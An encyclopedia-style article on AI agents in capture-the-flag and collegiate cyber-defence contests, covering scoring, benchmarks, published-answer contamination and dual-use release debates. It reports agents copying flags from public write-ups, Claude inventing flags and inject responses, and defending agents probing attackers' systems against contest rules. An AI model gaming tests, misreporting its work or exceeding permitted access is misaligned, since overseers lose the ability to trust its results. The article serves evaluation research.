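# Language models in hacking competitions and the dual-use question

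## Hacking contests, language-model agents and dual use

Capture the flag (CTF) is a computer security contest, named after the outdoor game, in which teams score points by solving challenges to find secret strings called flags. The DEF CON hacking conference has hosted one of the best-known contests since 1996, and organisers now hold contests online and in person throughout the year. Since at least 2023, people have also entered large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, either alone or as aids to human teams. Some of the more recent entries have won. People now cite the results in a wider debate about how much such models would help a real attacker, and whether developers should publish them, sell access to them or hold them back.

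A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that lets a person do something the owner did not intend, such as read another customer's records. An exploit is the code or series of actions that takes advantage of the flaw. In a contest, the target is a flag instead of customer records. The flag is a string of text that organisers place where contestants should be able to reach it only with a working exploit or a correct analysis of a file. Shellphish's *The 2026 iCTF Competition* (2026), a guide to a student contest, gives a typical example, ictf{all_work_and_no_play_makes_AI_a_dull_bot}. The fixed format lets software check an answer without a judge.

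### Formats and challenges

A jeopardy-format CTF consists of separate puzzles, grouped by category and each worth points. Teams download a file or connect to a server, solve the puzzles in roughly any order, and cannot obstruct one another. In *CTF Events*, a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, Janse van Rensburg and Baker (2021) examined 879 contests and found that more than 87% used this format.

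In the attack-defence format, each team attacks the other teams' services while protecting its own. Teams usually score at regular intervals, and the rules typically require services to stay available, so a team cannot defend a service by switching it off. Such contests cost more to run and need a sealed-off network, which helps explain why they made up nearly a quarter of the survey's in-person events but only about 5% of its online ones.

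Janse van Rensburg and Baker regard attack-defence as a more practical and less artificial model of security work than jeopardy, though they add that organisers can narrow the gap by choosing suitable challenges. Some of the artificiality is hard to remove. A jeopardy player knows that a solution exists, and no defender is watching for intruders or repairing the flaw.

Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, list six usual categories of challenge:

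- Crypto: recover a secret from weak or misused encryption.
- Forensics: find hidden data in files, copies of a computer's memory or recordings of network traffic.
- Pwn: break into a running program through a flaw in its compiled code.
- Reverse engineering: work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code.
- Web: attack a website or the interfaces behind it.
- Miscellaneous: anything else, often involving a new technology or an odd puzzle.

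Players originally valued CTFs as a legal place to practise attack and defence. Universities now build them into courses, and employers use them to train staff and assess skills. *Cyber Security Competitions*, an introduction by CTFd, the maker of a widely used contest platform, also lists recruitment as a use. Prizes at the DEF CON contest have little monetary value, but security specialists highly respect a win. An employer who treats a high place as a sign of skill therefore has reason to ask how much of the candidate's work was done by a model.

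### Scores, first solves and ties

The simplest contests give each challenge a fixed value. Others lower the value as more teams solve it, on the theory that a challenge many teams solve was probably easy. At the SHEcurity CTF (2026), for example, a challenge starts at 500 points and loses 10 with each additional solve, down to a minimum of 100. Many organisers apply the final value to everyone who solved the challenge, so a team's score can fall when other teams solve the same challenge later.

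Attack-defence contests need a different scoring formula. *A New Order for a New Era*, Order of the Overflow's rules for an earlier DEF CON final, allotted 40% of the score to attack, 40% to defence and 20% to "King of the Hill" challenges, which rewarded the teams with the top solutions.

Players call the first solve of a challenge "first blood", and some contests award extra points for it. *Things we will not implement*, a statement by the developers of the contest platform rCTF, rejects the practice because the bonus also rewards a convenient time zone, a large team and being free when the contest opens. An automated player has all of these advantages if its operators can afford to run many copies at once.

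The CTFd platform breaks ties in favor of the team that reached the score first. If several teams solve everything, they are ranked by when they finished.

The hypothetical scoreboard below shows how much a team's rank depends on the counting method. Two hundred teams have registered for a contest with ten challenges, each worth 100 points.

| Place | Team | Points | Time of last solve |
|---|---|---|---|
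| 1 | Alder | 1,000 | 4 h 05 min |
| 2 | Birch | 1,000 | 9 h 30 min |
| 12 | Cedar (an AI entry) | 800 | 2 h 15 min |
| 13 | Damson | 800 | 11 h 40 min |
| 80 | Elm | 100 | 20 h 10 min |
| 81–200 | 120 other teams | 0 | none |

Cedar came 12th of 200 registered teams, which puts it in the top 6%. But 120 of those teams solved nothing, and some may never have opened a challenge. Among the 80 teams that scored, Cedar is in the top 15%. Suppose also that only 30 teams solved at least half of the challenges. Cedar is then in the top 40% of that group. All three figures are correct, so someone writing a press release can choose the most flattering. CTFtime, a community site that rates teams across many contests, counts only teams with more than zero points when it calculates the size of the field. The table also shows that Cedar and Damson both solved eight challenges, so Cedar ranked higher on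 time alone.

### From automated players to agents

Automated systems competed in hacking contests before language models did. In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven machines found and patched flaws in unfamiliar software and attacked one another's services without human help. DARPA (2016) named Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, the winner of the $2 million first prize. Mayhem then joined the human contest at DEF CON and finished last, although it pulled ahead of human teams many times, according to the organisers' account, *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (Legitimate Business Syndicate, 2016).

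Those machines combined specialised program-analysis techniques and could work only in a narrow, purpose-built environment. A language model can read the challenge description as a person would and write code for that challenge. In a chatbot, the model only produces text, so a person has to try its suggestions and report the results. An agent is a language model that runs tools, reads the results and chooses its next step in a loop. The software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act is called the scaffold.

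*From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026), an essay by a security researcher who also plays in CTFs, describes how builders often divide the work among components. One plans, others carry out the steps, and another checks whether the evidence supports the claimed result. The check is there because agents often mistake a plausible explanation for a verified solution. Memory helps keep agents from forgetting what they have tried and trying it again.

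In a hacking contest, it is unusually easy to check whether an attempt worked, because the scoring system either accepts or rejects the flag. Intruders on real networks seldom get such a clear signal, and a wrong guess may alert someone.

The scaffold can change a result considerably. Shapira cites an April 2026 study in which Gemini 3 Pro solved 52% of a set of challenges in an environment with many security tools and 42.5% in a plainer one. A score therefore reflects the model's tools, number of attempts and computing budget as well as the model itself, and two teams that enter the same model may be entering quite different systems.

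### What "AI won" can mean

Reports that an AI has won a hacking contest, or beaten human hackers, can refer to any of three results.

In an autonomous entry, the agent solves challenges without human help during play. At AI Village's *HalCTF*, a contest at DEF CON in 2026, agents worked on their own once a run began. People still build the scaffold, pick the model and pay for the computing beforehand. Researchers can also compare agents with human teams outside the event. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes one such test, in which researchers gave four agents the same information about each challenge that human teams had received, and let each attempt run until the agent produced a valid flag or exhausted its budget.

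In a human-led entry, people direct the work and use AI as an aid, but how much they rely on it varies widely. One player may ask a chatbot to explain an error message, while another hands over whole challenges and steps in only when the agent gets stuck. Xi and colleagues use a separate "hybrid" level for teams that combine the two ways of working.

A flag is the same string whoever finds it, so it is not evidence of which kind of entry earned it. Xi and colleagues, who run a student contest for language models, therefore accept a solution only with conversation logs or a record of the agent's actions, and give no credit for an unexplained jump to the right answer. Their contest's rankings also need to be read alongside its rules, because in 2025 solved challenges made up only 30% of the score, while creativity made up 50% and presentation 20%. A team could also earn bonus credit for an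 autonomous system that had solved nothing.

The remaining possibility is that the score comes from a benchmark of old public challenges rather than a contest. Researchers collect the challenges from past events and run models on them. The test is repeatable, but there are no rivals, and the researchers decide how many attempts to allow. Shapira gives two examples of recent high scores. By 2024 an agent had solved 81 of 85 usable tasks in a high-school-level set, with five attempts at each. More recently, Meta reported that its Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of the 40 professional-level challenges in the Cybench set, counting single attempts.

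The weakness of these scores is that the solutions may already be online, and so in the model's training data. Shapira also cites CTFusion, a project that connects agents to live contests. In its tests, agents scored 14.4% on static challenges and 6.3% on live ones. Familiar solutions to the static challenges could explain the drop, but so could harder live challenges, and the two percentages alone are not enough to tell which. Old challenges are still useful because a model that does badly on them, given good tools and a fair budget, is unlikely to do well on new ones of the same difficulty.

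### Dual use

A capability or tool is dual-use if it serves both defenders and attackers. Security specialists argued about dual use long before language models, most often over penetration-testing software. A penetration test is an attack on a system, made with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before somebody else does. Metasploit, which the security researcher H. D. Moore released in 2003, collects exploits for known vulnerabilities so that testers can run them without writing their own. An administrator can use it to confirm that a patch has worked, and a criminal can use it to attack an unpatched system. The two uses differ in whether the owner has given permission, which software cannot reliably check.

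Supporters of open publication say that capable attackers already have private tools, and that a public tool lets everybody else see how vulnerable they are. Critics answer that it reduces the skill and time an attack requires. The effect of publication depends largely on how quickly defenders act on what they learn. In 2016 DARPA cited an estimate that software flaws went ten months on average before somebody found and patched them, a long time for an exploit to stay useful.

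The argument also applies to agents, with some adjustment. An exploit collection covers flaws that are already known, and its user must know which exploit to choose. An agent can make that choice itself and may find flaws that nobody has recorded, which could help both a short-staffed maintainer and an unskilled attacker. How much each benefits depends partly on what they could already do with existing tools and partly on who has access to the model.

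### Forms of access to a model

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Safeguards are the measures meant to stop misuse: filters, monitoring, account bans and refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Where the weights are held determines which of these safeguards the developer still controls.

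| Form of access | Who can use the model | Safeguards the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Access through the company's servers | Customers, and often the general public | All of them; the developer can also change or withdraw the model |
| Restricted release | Selected organisations only | Usually all of them, plus a check on who gets in |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the published weights | Refusal training, until a user removes it; no control over private copies |
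| Leaked weights | Anyone who obtains a copy that spread without the developer's consent | Only what training had already put into that copy, and users can remove it |

A developer can best notice misuse when people use its model through its own servers, because every request passes through its systems. The safeguards can still fail because filters miss things, users disguise their purpose, and banned customers can open new accounts.

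Restricted release limits who can use a model. The developer may then relax refusals for vetted defenders, who have legitimate reasons to ask for exploits. If the developer shares the model's weights, it also depends on each recipient to keep them secure.

With open weights, developers have most of their influence before publication, when they can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and test it. Afterwards, a user can retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A licence may forbid misuse but is unlikely to deter a criminal. Leaked weights can be copied and retrained in the same way, but the developer may never have prepared that version for the public. A copy from early in development might have no refusal training at all.

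Scaffolds complicate these distinctions because people can publish a scaffold without publishing a model. If a public scaffold sends its requests to a model on a company's servers, the company can still refuse them or close the account, but it cannot do either if the user connects the scaffold to open weights on a private machine.

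## Palisade Research's contests between AI agents and human teams

In March 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, opened two online hacking contests to AI agents. Hundreds of teams registered for one and thousands for the other, and people and agents appeared on the same scoreboards. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that four of the seven agents in the first contest, AI vs. Humans, solved 19 of the 20 challenges. In Cyber Apocalypse, a week later, the best agent solved 20 of 62 and the others solved five or fewer. Later models do far better than those of early 2025.

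| Agent | AI vs. Humans: solved (of 20) | Place | Cyber Apocalypse: solved (of 62) | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | 20 | 859 |
| Palisade Claude Code | 19 | 21 | 5 | 2,496 |
| FCT | 19 | 30 | – | – |
| imperturbable | 19 | 33 | – | – |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 | – | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 | – | – |
| Palisade React&Plan | 14 | 66 | 2 | 3,199 |
| Palisade Aider | – | – | 3 | 2,953 |

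CAI is a hacking toolkit from the Spanish company Alias Robotics. Claude Code is Anthropic's general coding agent, which Palisade entered with little more than instructions for solving CTF challenges.

### AI vs. Humans

Palisade ran this event on 14–16 March with Hack The Box, a company whose online platform lets people practise hacking legally. Teams had 48 hours, and the AI entries competed for $7,500 in prizes. All 20 challenges were in cryptography or reverse engineering, and contestants could solve them on their own computers. Palisade chose them to make entry easy for AI teams, whose agents would not have to deal with a remote machine. It set the difficulty by testing its own React&Plan agent on older tasks and aimed for AI to solve about half the challenges, but even React&Plan solved 14 of the 20.

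CAI's 20th place put it in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams and the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved at least one challenge. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges. CAI was therefore the fastest of the teams that missed one, and one more flag would have tied it with the leaders on points.

The best human teams kept pace with the agents. When Palisade asked how, players credited their long experience and familiarity with standard techniques. This suggests much of the contest rewarded knowledge of familiar puzzle types, which a model can also learn from public solutions.

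No agent solved the remaining challenge. Hack The Box guessed that it might have required inspecting a program while it ran or untangling deliberately scrambled code, but had not confirmed either. The first guess doesn't explain the failure well, because the agents could run programs.

Petrov and Volkov describe the agents as fully autonomous, but CAI's developers, in *CAI* (2025), describe their setup as "mostly autonomous", with minimal human supervision. CAI, the highest-placed AI entry, may therefore not meet a strict definition of autonomy.

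Accounts of the event also disagree about the number of teams. Hack The Box counts 403 human teams and eight AI teams. Palisade counts 403 registered teams in all, human and AI, and has published the event data behind its results. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025), a later paper from the CAI team, gives a total of 163.

### Cyber Apocalypse

Hack The Box's annual Cyber Apocalypse contest ran on 21–26 March in 2025 and attracted 18,369 players in 8,129 teams, of which 3,994 solved at least one challenge. CAI placed 859th, in the top 11% of registered teams and the top 22% of those that scored.

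Counting inactive teams makes low-placed agents look much stronger. React&Plan solved two of the 62 challenges and finished ahead of about 60% of registered teams, but about four in five of the teams that scored did better.

The challenges suited the agents much less than those of the week before. They covered 11 categories, and about two-thirds required contestants to interact with an external machine, which Palisade's scaffolds could not do properly. Petrov and Volkov blame this for their agents' poor results, but it is probably only part of the explanation. Claude Code solved at most five of the roughly 20 challenges that did not need an external machine. Palisade had also chosen the difficulty of the earlier contest with AI in mind, which was not the case for most of these challenges.

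CAI placed low simply because its developers switched it off after three hours in both contests. In Cyber Apocalypse, it was then 22nd, with 30 of 77 flags (some challenges had more than one), but it fell to 859th as other teams kept playing for days. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite the early position as evidence that CAI outperformed 99.7% of teams at its peak. But three hours into a five-day event, many of those teams may hardly have started.

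CAI captured 30 flags in three hours, up from 19 in the same amount of time in the earlier contest. This is weak evidence that the agent had improved, although its developers also present it as a clear improvement. CAI completed only one more challenge, 20 instead of 19, and in the earlier contest it had almost run out of challenges to solve.

Development effort seems to have mattered more in the second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, than in the first, AI vs. Humans. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold, while the person behind imperturbable spent 17. In AI vs. Humans both solved 19 challenges, as did the nearly unmodified Claude Code. In Cyber Apocalypse CAI solved four times as many as Claude Code, even though it played for only three hours. A purpose-built scaffold may help little on self-contained puzzles but a good deal when an agent has to work with other machines.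 The second contest had just four agents, so this is only a reasonable guess.

### Crowdsourced elicitation

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model on a particular task, for example by giving it better tools or instructions. Laboratories and safety organisations usually do this themselves when they test for dangerous capabilities. If they do it badly, they may report that a model cannot do something that it could do with the right setup.

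Petrov and Volkov give two examples. Success rates on Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, were originally 5% for one kind of memory flaw and 24% for a harder kind. Google's Project Naptime raised these to 100% and 76% by changing the agent. On InterCode-CTF, the high-school-level set, an earlier study reported up to 40% with GPT-4o. Palisade reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of work.

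A similar dispute followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. In OpenAI's tests, it was about as good at CTF challenges as its predecessor, o3. XBOW (2025), a company that sells automated penetration testing, reported that its own agent's performance more than doubled with GPT-5. XBOW has a commercial reason to stress the value of a good scaffold, but the result fits the other two examples.

In crowdsourced elicitation, an organiser sets a task, offers prizes and lets outside teams compete to get the best performance from models of their choice. The best result depends less on one laboratory's assumptions. It is also closer to what a risk assessor needs to know, because an attacker can copy the most successful setup and ignore the failures. A contest also lets the organiser compare AI agents with human teams.

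The two events give this idea mixed support. In AI vs. Humans, outside teams did no better than Palisade's own Claude Code entry, which also solved 19 challenges and needed little development. An organisation that had tested only React&Plan would have underestimated AI, but could have corrected this by trying another agent in-house. Cyber Apocalypse is better evidence that outsiders can help, since CAI solved 20 challenges while Palisade's best agent solved five. However, Palisade knew that its agents did worse because their scaffolds were unsuited to most of the tasks.

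The contests attracted few AI entries. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build offensive AI tools, expecting them to want the publicity, but none accepted and most never replied. One frontier laboratory and one research team accepted invitations, and CAI's developers and some individuals volunteered without being invited. A contest with so few entries can reveal a capability that a laboratory has missed, but a poor result would not show that the capability is absent.

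### The one-hour estimate

Petrov and Volkov also used Cyber Apocalypse to estimate how demanding a task AI could manage. They borrowed the 50% time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had applied the measure to software engineering. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, at which AI succeeds half the time. AI vs. Humans was unsuitable because the agents had solved nearly all the challenges, leaving too few failures to show where success began to decline.

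The calculation works as follows:

1. For each challenge, measure how long people took from first opening the files, or starting the challenge's server, to submitting the flag. Take the median.
2. Record whether AI solved the challenge.
3. Fit a curve showing how the chance of an AI success falls as the human time rises, and find the time at which it passes 50%.

The answer was about one hour. The hour describes the human effort, and an agent may need only minutes for the same challenge.

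The contest was open to both beginners and professionals, so the result depends on which humans count as experts. Petrov and Volkov therefore repeated the calculation using different shares of the leaderboard as the experts. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports a horizon of 1.3 hours for the top 1% of teams. The other shares gave estimates of a similar order of magnitude.

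The one-hour figure is only a rough measure of the size of task these agents could handle. People who never finish a challenge have no finishing time, so the median for a hard challenge comes from the stronger players and understates how long an ordinary player would need. But the clock keeps running while a player sleeps or works on something else, which inflates the times. CAI's early exit could also have affected the figure, since it may never have attempted some of the challenges it left unsolved.

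Another estimate from the same summer was ten times lower. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), a self-described rough research note, applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks and found a 50% horizon of six minutes. Part of the gap may come from the note's measure of human time, which was often based on first-solve times. The fastest team takes less time than a typical expert, so using its time gives a shorter horizon for the same AI performance. In a discussion of the note on the forum LessWrong, its author agreed that this could be a significant reason for the low result.

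Newer models have exceeded both estimates. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the research firm Lyptus found that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded that trend.

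### GPT-5 at ASIS CTF

Palisade next entered a single model in contests designed for strong human teams. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes three entries, all in live jeopardy contests with newly written challenges. The model did best in the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, a 24-hour event in September 2025 that was one of the year's most highly rated on CTFtime.

| Contest | GPT-5's place | Teams that scored | Position among them |
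|---|---|---|---|
| ASIS CTF qualifier | 25 | 368 | top 7% |
| corCTF | 49 | 474 | top 10% |
| snakeCTF qualifier | 43 | 518 | top 8% |

Counting all 715 registered teams would put the ASIS result in the top 3.5%, but Reworr and colleagues rightly lead with the less flattering figure.

Palisade's staff either pasted a challenge into ChatGPT with its files and asked for a solution, or used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. ChatGPT sometimes gave a wrong solution, and a person then showed it the error message and it corrected itself. The ChatGPT runs were less independent than the agents' play in March, because a person passed material between the contest and the model. But the person did not need to supply the solution, and anyone with a subscription could have done the same.

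Palisade competed while the contest was running and placed 25th in the live standings. The Flat Network Society, then ranked third in the world, came 24th, and thehackerscrew, ranked seventh, came 26th. Palisade's result reflects one weekend of play by GPT-5 and its operators together. The Flat Network Society's result may have depended on how many of its members took part, and finishing one place behind it does not make GPT-5 the equal of the third-best team in the world.

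GPT-5 was in the top three for about a third of the ASIS contest and then fell back. CAI had also dropped in the rankings in March, but it had been switched off. GPT-5 more likely fell because it quickly solved the challenges it could, while human teams kept making progress on the rest.

Across the three contests, GPT-5 solved ten challenges. One of the harder ones, Empties, required recovering a secret key from a set of signed messages, and only 32 of the 368 ASIS teams solved it. GPT-5 Pro, a version of the model that spends longer on each answer, solved it in 35 minutes with two requests. The median human time, excluding Palisade's own entry, was 5 hours 52 minutes, but the fastest team needed 25 minutes. Human times are counted from when the organisers publish a challenge and include any time a team spent on other challenges, so the tenfold gap between the median and GPT-5 Pro's time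 is not a measure of how much faster the model worked.

Another of the ten, Control, required a program to regulate a simulated power supply. In their introduction, Reworr and colleagues call this "controlling simulated power grid systems", which makes it sound more alarming than it was. The task involved a single circuit, and much of the work was control engineering. It was still difficult, and fewer than one team in ten solved it.

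The paper says that AI systems of the time needed scaffolding and human guidance to link separate exploits into a campaign, and it does not claim that GPT-5 could carry out a whole attack. It nevertheless recommends restricting the release of open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. The contest results support the concern that models are skilled at hacking, but they do not show how much that skill would add to what attackers could already do.

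### Fresh challenges and published answers

An agent can memorise write-ups, the published solutions to old challenges, during training, and one with web access can also look them up during a test. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) investigated both problems in *CTFusion*.

The study covered three models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with two existing scaffolds. The public set was 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, which collects tasks from student contests held between 2017 and 2023. The live set came from five contests in July and August 2025. Each of the six combinations had three attempts at each challenge, with a limit of about $3 per attempt, and one correct flag in the three attempts counted as a success.

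All six combinations did worse on the live challenges than on the public set (6.3% against 14.4% on average), and most success rates fell by more than half. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets. An old benchmark may therefore still show which of two models is better, even if it overstates what both can do.

Lee and colleagues compared difficulty using the weight that CTFtime gives each contest. The live contests averaged 39.6 and the older ones 31.6, so the live set was probably somewhat harder. The researchers consider the two sets broadly comparable but acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of memorised answers.

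Lee and colleagues also told agents not to use prior knowledge of a challenge. With two of the models, this reduced successes on the public set from 49 of 360 to 35. They interpret the drop as a sign that the agents had been reconstructing known solutions. The test is weak, because an instruction cannot remove what a model has memorised and may also keep the model from using legitimate security knowledge.

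The evidence of copying during a test is much stronger. When Lee and colleagues gave one of the scaffolds a web search tool, its success on the public set rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 cases of what they call cheating. In 63 the agent copied a flag from a public source, and in the other eight it used a write-up. One agent installed a software package published by the benchmark's makers and read the answer from it.

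Human players also search the web, which is an ordinary way to learn a technique during a live contest. If the challenge is old, however, the same search can return the answer. Removing an AI agent's search tool prevents this, but a real attacker would have that tool. In a live contest, researchers can let agents search, provided that nobody posts the flags before the event ends.

In CTFusion's live test at SekaiCTF, which 2,239 teams entered in August 2025, five of the six combinations solved nothing. The other would have placed 651st among the 1,054 teams that scored, but all six shared one team account, so the scoreboard did not list them separately. Three weeks later GPT-5 came 25th at ASIS. It was a newer model, people passed its errors back to it, and its attempts did not have the same $3 limit. The CTFusion scores therefore understated the best that AI could do on fresh challenges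 that summer.

Its findings on categories have not held up generally either. Forensics was the agents' worst category, at about 5% on the public set, and cryptography was not much better at 10%. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), which reviews several benchmarks, lists both among the stronger categories for language models. The review also finds that scaffolds raise scores in every category, so the scaffold may be the cause of a weakness in one test.

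Scores on NYU CTF Bench have risen steeply. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on agents that revise their own methods, reports that GPT-4 had the best result in the original study, at 5%. Shapira reports that Claude Opus 4.5 reached 59% in an April 2026 study. Published answers may account for some of that rise, but GPT-5's results on new challenges suggest that much of it is real.

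## Claude in student hacking and defence competitions

Between February and June 2025, Anthropic entered its model Claude in seven security competitions, most of them designed for people. Claude placed well in the easier puzzle contests and solved nothing in the two hardest. Anthropic (2025) described the entries that August. In 2026 Anthropic returned to one of the events, an American contest in which university students defend a business network, and a team made up entirely of Claude agents took part in the national final.

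### Seven entries in 2025

| Event | Task | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| Western collegiate defence qualifier, 8 February | Network defence, 8 hours | 10th of 28 |
| picoCTF, 7–17 March | Puzzles, beginner to expert | 297th of 10,460; solved 32 of 41 |
| AI vs. Humans, 14–16 March | Puzzles | 30th of 161; solved 19 of 20 |
| Western collegiate defence regional, 28 March | Network defence, 16 hours over two days | 6th of 9 |
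| PlaidCTF, 4 April | Expert puzzles | Solved none |
| DEF CON CTF qualifier, 12–14 April | Expert challenges | Solved none |
| Airbnb contest, 24–26 June | Puzzles, invited technology companies only | 39th of about 180; solved 15 of 30 |

Anthropic says Claude often placed in the top 25%. Claude did so in three of the seven events: picoCTF, AI vs. Humans and the Airbnb contest.

Claude's highest placing was in the top 3% of all teams at picoCTF, which Carnegie Mellon University runs for school and college students. Among the 6,533 teams that solved at least one challenge, Claude was in the top 5%. This is still a strong result, but the contest is mainly for high-school students, so it is weak evidence of how Claude compares with professionals.

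The amount of human help varied. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reports that Keane Lucas, a researcher at Anthropic, started picoCTF by pasting the first challenge into the ordinary Claude chat. Claude progressed most slowly while a person passed material back and forth, and sped up once it could use a computer with common security tools. At AI vs. Humans, it could read the challenge files and submit flags itself, and the researcher who had started it went back to moving house. Axios reports that across several contests, people mostly helped by installing software.

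Claude was fast on the challenges it could solve, partly because Anthropic ran several copies at once. In the Airbnb contest, it solved 13 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place, then solved only two more in two days and dropped to 39th. GPT-5 later fell back in a similar way at ASIS CTF.

Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF and made up flags when it was stuck, according to the summary of Lucas's (2025) DEF CON talk, *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You*. About 70% of the teams that entered also solved nothing, so the invented flags are more remarkable than the zero score. If a model made up a flaw in a paid security test, somebody would have to spend time finding out that it did not exist.

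Long sessions caused other problems. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When Claude neared the limit, it summarised its progress and continued from the summary. This generally worked, but in one defence qualifier Claude eventually drifted into quasi-philosophical reflection and stopped doing the work, for reasons Anthropic does not fully understand. At the regional, one server showed anyone who logged in an animated aquarium, which a person could have stopped with a keystroke. The pictures of fish filled Claude's context window, and its next summary left out that it had been trying to log in.

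### How collegiate cyber defence works

In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), students take over an unfamiliar company network full of weaknesses and keep it running while professionals attack it and volunteers play customers and employees. Unlike in an attack-defence CTF, the students may not attack anyone. NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), the national rules for the 2026 season, limit each university to one team of up to eight full-time students.

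Teams earn points by keeping services such as email and websites available and by completing business tasks, called injects. They lose points for outages, for successful break-ins and for using the organisers' recovery services. If a team correctly identifies a break-in and explains how to repair the damage, the judges may reduce the penalty.

A team therefore has to weigh security against business needs. Shutting down a vulnerable email server keeps intruders out, but the team loses points and the imaginary staff can't work. At the 2026 final, attackers took one team's main identity systems offline. UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026) describes how its students had to rebuild them from scratch while business requests kept arriving.

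A puzzle also has a definite end, when the player submits the right flag. A defender can check that a website loads but has no equivalent way to check that an intruder has gone. Kalen McNab, a member of the 2026 winning team, said in Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026) that the contest puts more emphasis on watching for unfamiliar network traffic, because real attackers try to stay unnoticed. An agent has to keep watching for hours, and in 2025 Claude had lost track of what it was doing during this kind of work.

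Claude had some advantages over the human teams in both of its defence competitions that year. In the qualifier, attackers targeted it less aggressively than they targeted the human teams, although its operators had mistakenly given it an outdated tool. For the regional, the operators improved the tools and assigned different agents to tasks such as securing machines and responding to break-ins. Anthropic says that Claude's services withstood some attacks that did more damage to the human teams. But Claude came sixth of nine, even though it did not have to protect physical equipment such as security cameras.

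### The Western regional in March 2026

Anthropic entered two AI teams in the February 2026 qualifier for the Western region and one in the regional final at the end of March. The most detailed account of the final is *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*, by Qweary (2026), a volunteer attacker. Two Anthropic research fellows fielded a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents, which finished fifth of nine. The team was again excused from defending some physical devices.

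The agents kept fewer services running than most student teams did. They were much more productive on business tasks, and Qweary believes they submitted more responses than all the other teams combined. However, the judges found more than half of these responses nonsensical, invented or incomplete. A company using such a system would need somebody to check its output, which would use up some of the time saved.

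After exchanging messages with the attackers, the agents also began shutting down their own services, apparently because they believed intruders had tampered with them. They eventually corrected this, but recovery was slow. The agents also probed the attackers' systems, which is against the rules. The national rules prescribe immediate disqualification for attacks outside a team's own network, though regions can vary them. The organisers talked to the AI team about the rules, and the team kept its place in the results.

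Moving from sixth of nine to fifth of nine in a year is little evidence of progress, because the network, the attackers and the student teams had all changed. Qweary had also built an attack tool on Claude and persuaded Anthropic to pay for the attackers' use of the model, and so is not a neutral observer. But the account includes many details unflattering to Anthropic's team, which Qweary had little reason to invent.

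### The national final in April 2026

Ten student teams, nine regional winners and one wildcard, competed online in the national final on 24–25 April, along with an eleventh team made up entirely of Claude agents. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the Claude team had as many as 32 agents and little help from Anthropic's staff, while the other teams had eight students each. Dakota State University won, followed by the University of Virginia and Western Washington University, and the Claude team finished seventh.

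The seventh place is probably unofficial. NCCDC's rules require competitors to be full-time students and exclude exhibition teams from the rankings, and Dakota State University counts only ten teams in the final. The agents finished behind six student teams but outscored four other strong ones, so the Star's conclusion that AI cannot yet match the country's most promising students is too sweeping.

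Some of the difference between teams may have come from the attackers they faced. A second account, *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (Qweary, 2026), puts the number of attackers at about 30, with two to four assigned to each team. Teams assigned more skilled or persistent attackers would have had a harder contest.

The student teams also had less capable AI tools than Anthropic's team. Magill, the captain of the University of Central Florida's team, writes in the essay *CCDC* that students had a chatbot but no agents, while the attackers could use whatever they liked. The final therefore compared Claude agents with students who had some AI help, and cannot show how either would have done against students without AI.

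David Cowen and Evan Anderson, both security professionals, attacked the AI team. They used Claude Code to plan and carry out much of the work, and sometimes left it running while they went out for food. During one lunch, an agent noticed that the defenders had installed new software, used it to break into the machine and shared its access with other agents. Cowen was impressed, but said the agents were only as good as the people using them. He and Anderson gave them narrow tasks and watched for serious mistakes.

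Dan Borges, who was attacking a student team, valued agents for handling repetitive work on dozens of machines while he planned the next stage. But one of his agents installed malicious software on his own computer to learn what the software did, which Borges called "absolutely the worst idea I have ever heard". The error was obvious to an expert watching the screen, but a less experienced attacker might have missed it.

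These verdicts mostly concern the attacking agents. The best evidence on how the defending agents behaved comes from the regional a month earlier, and some of the faults seen there may have been fixed by April. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, December 2026) reported that two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the British government's most difficult cyber range, a simulated network for testing whole attacks. That was a test of attack, so it does not show how well the models would defend.

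### Claude on both sides of a network

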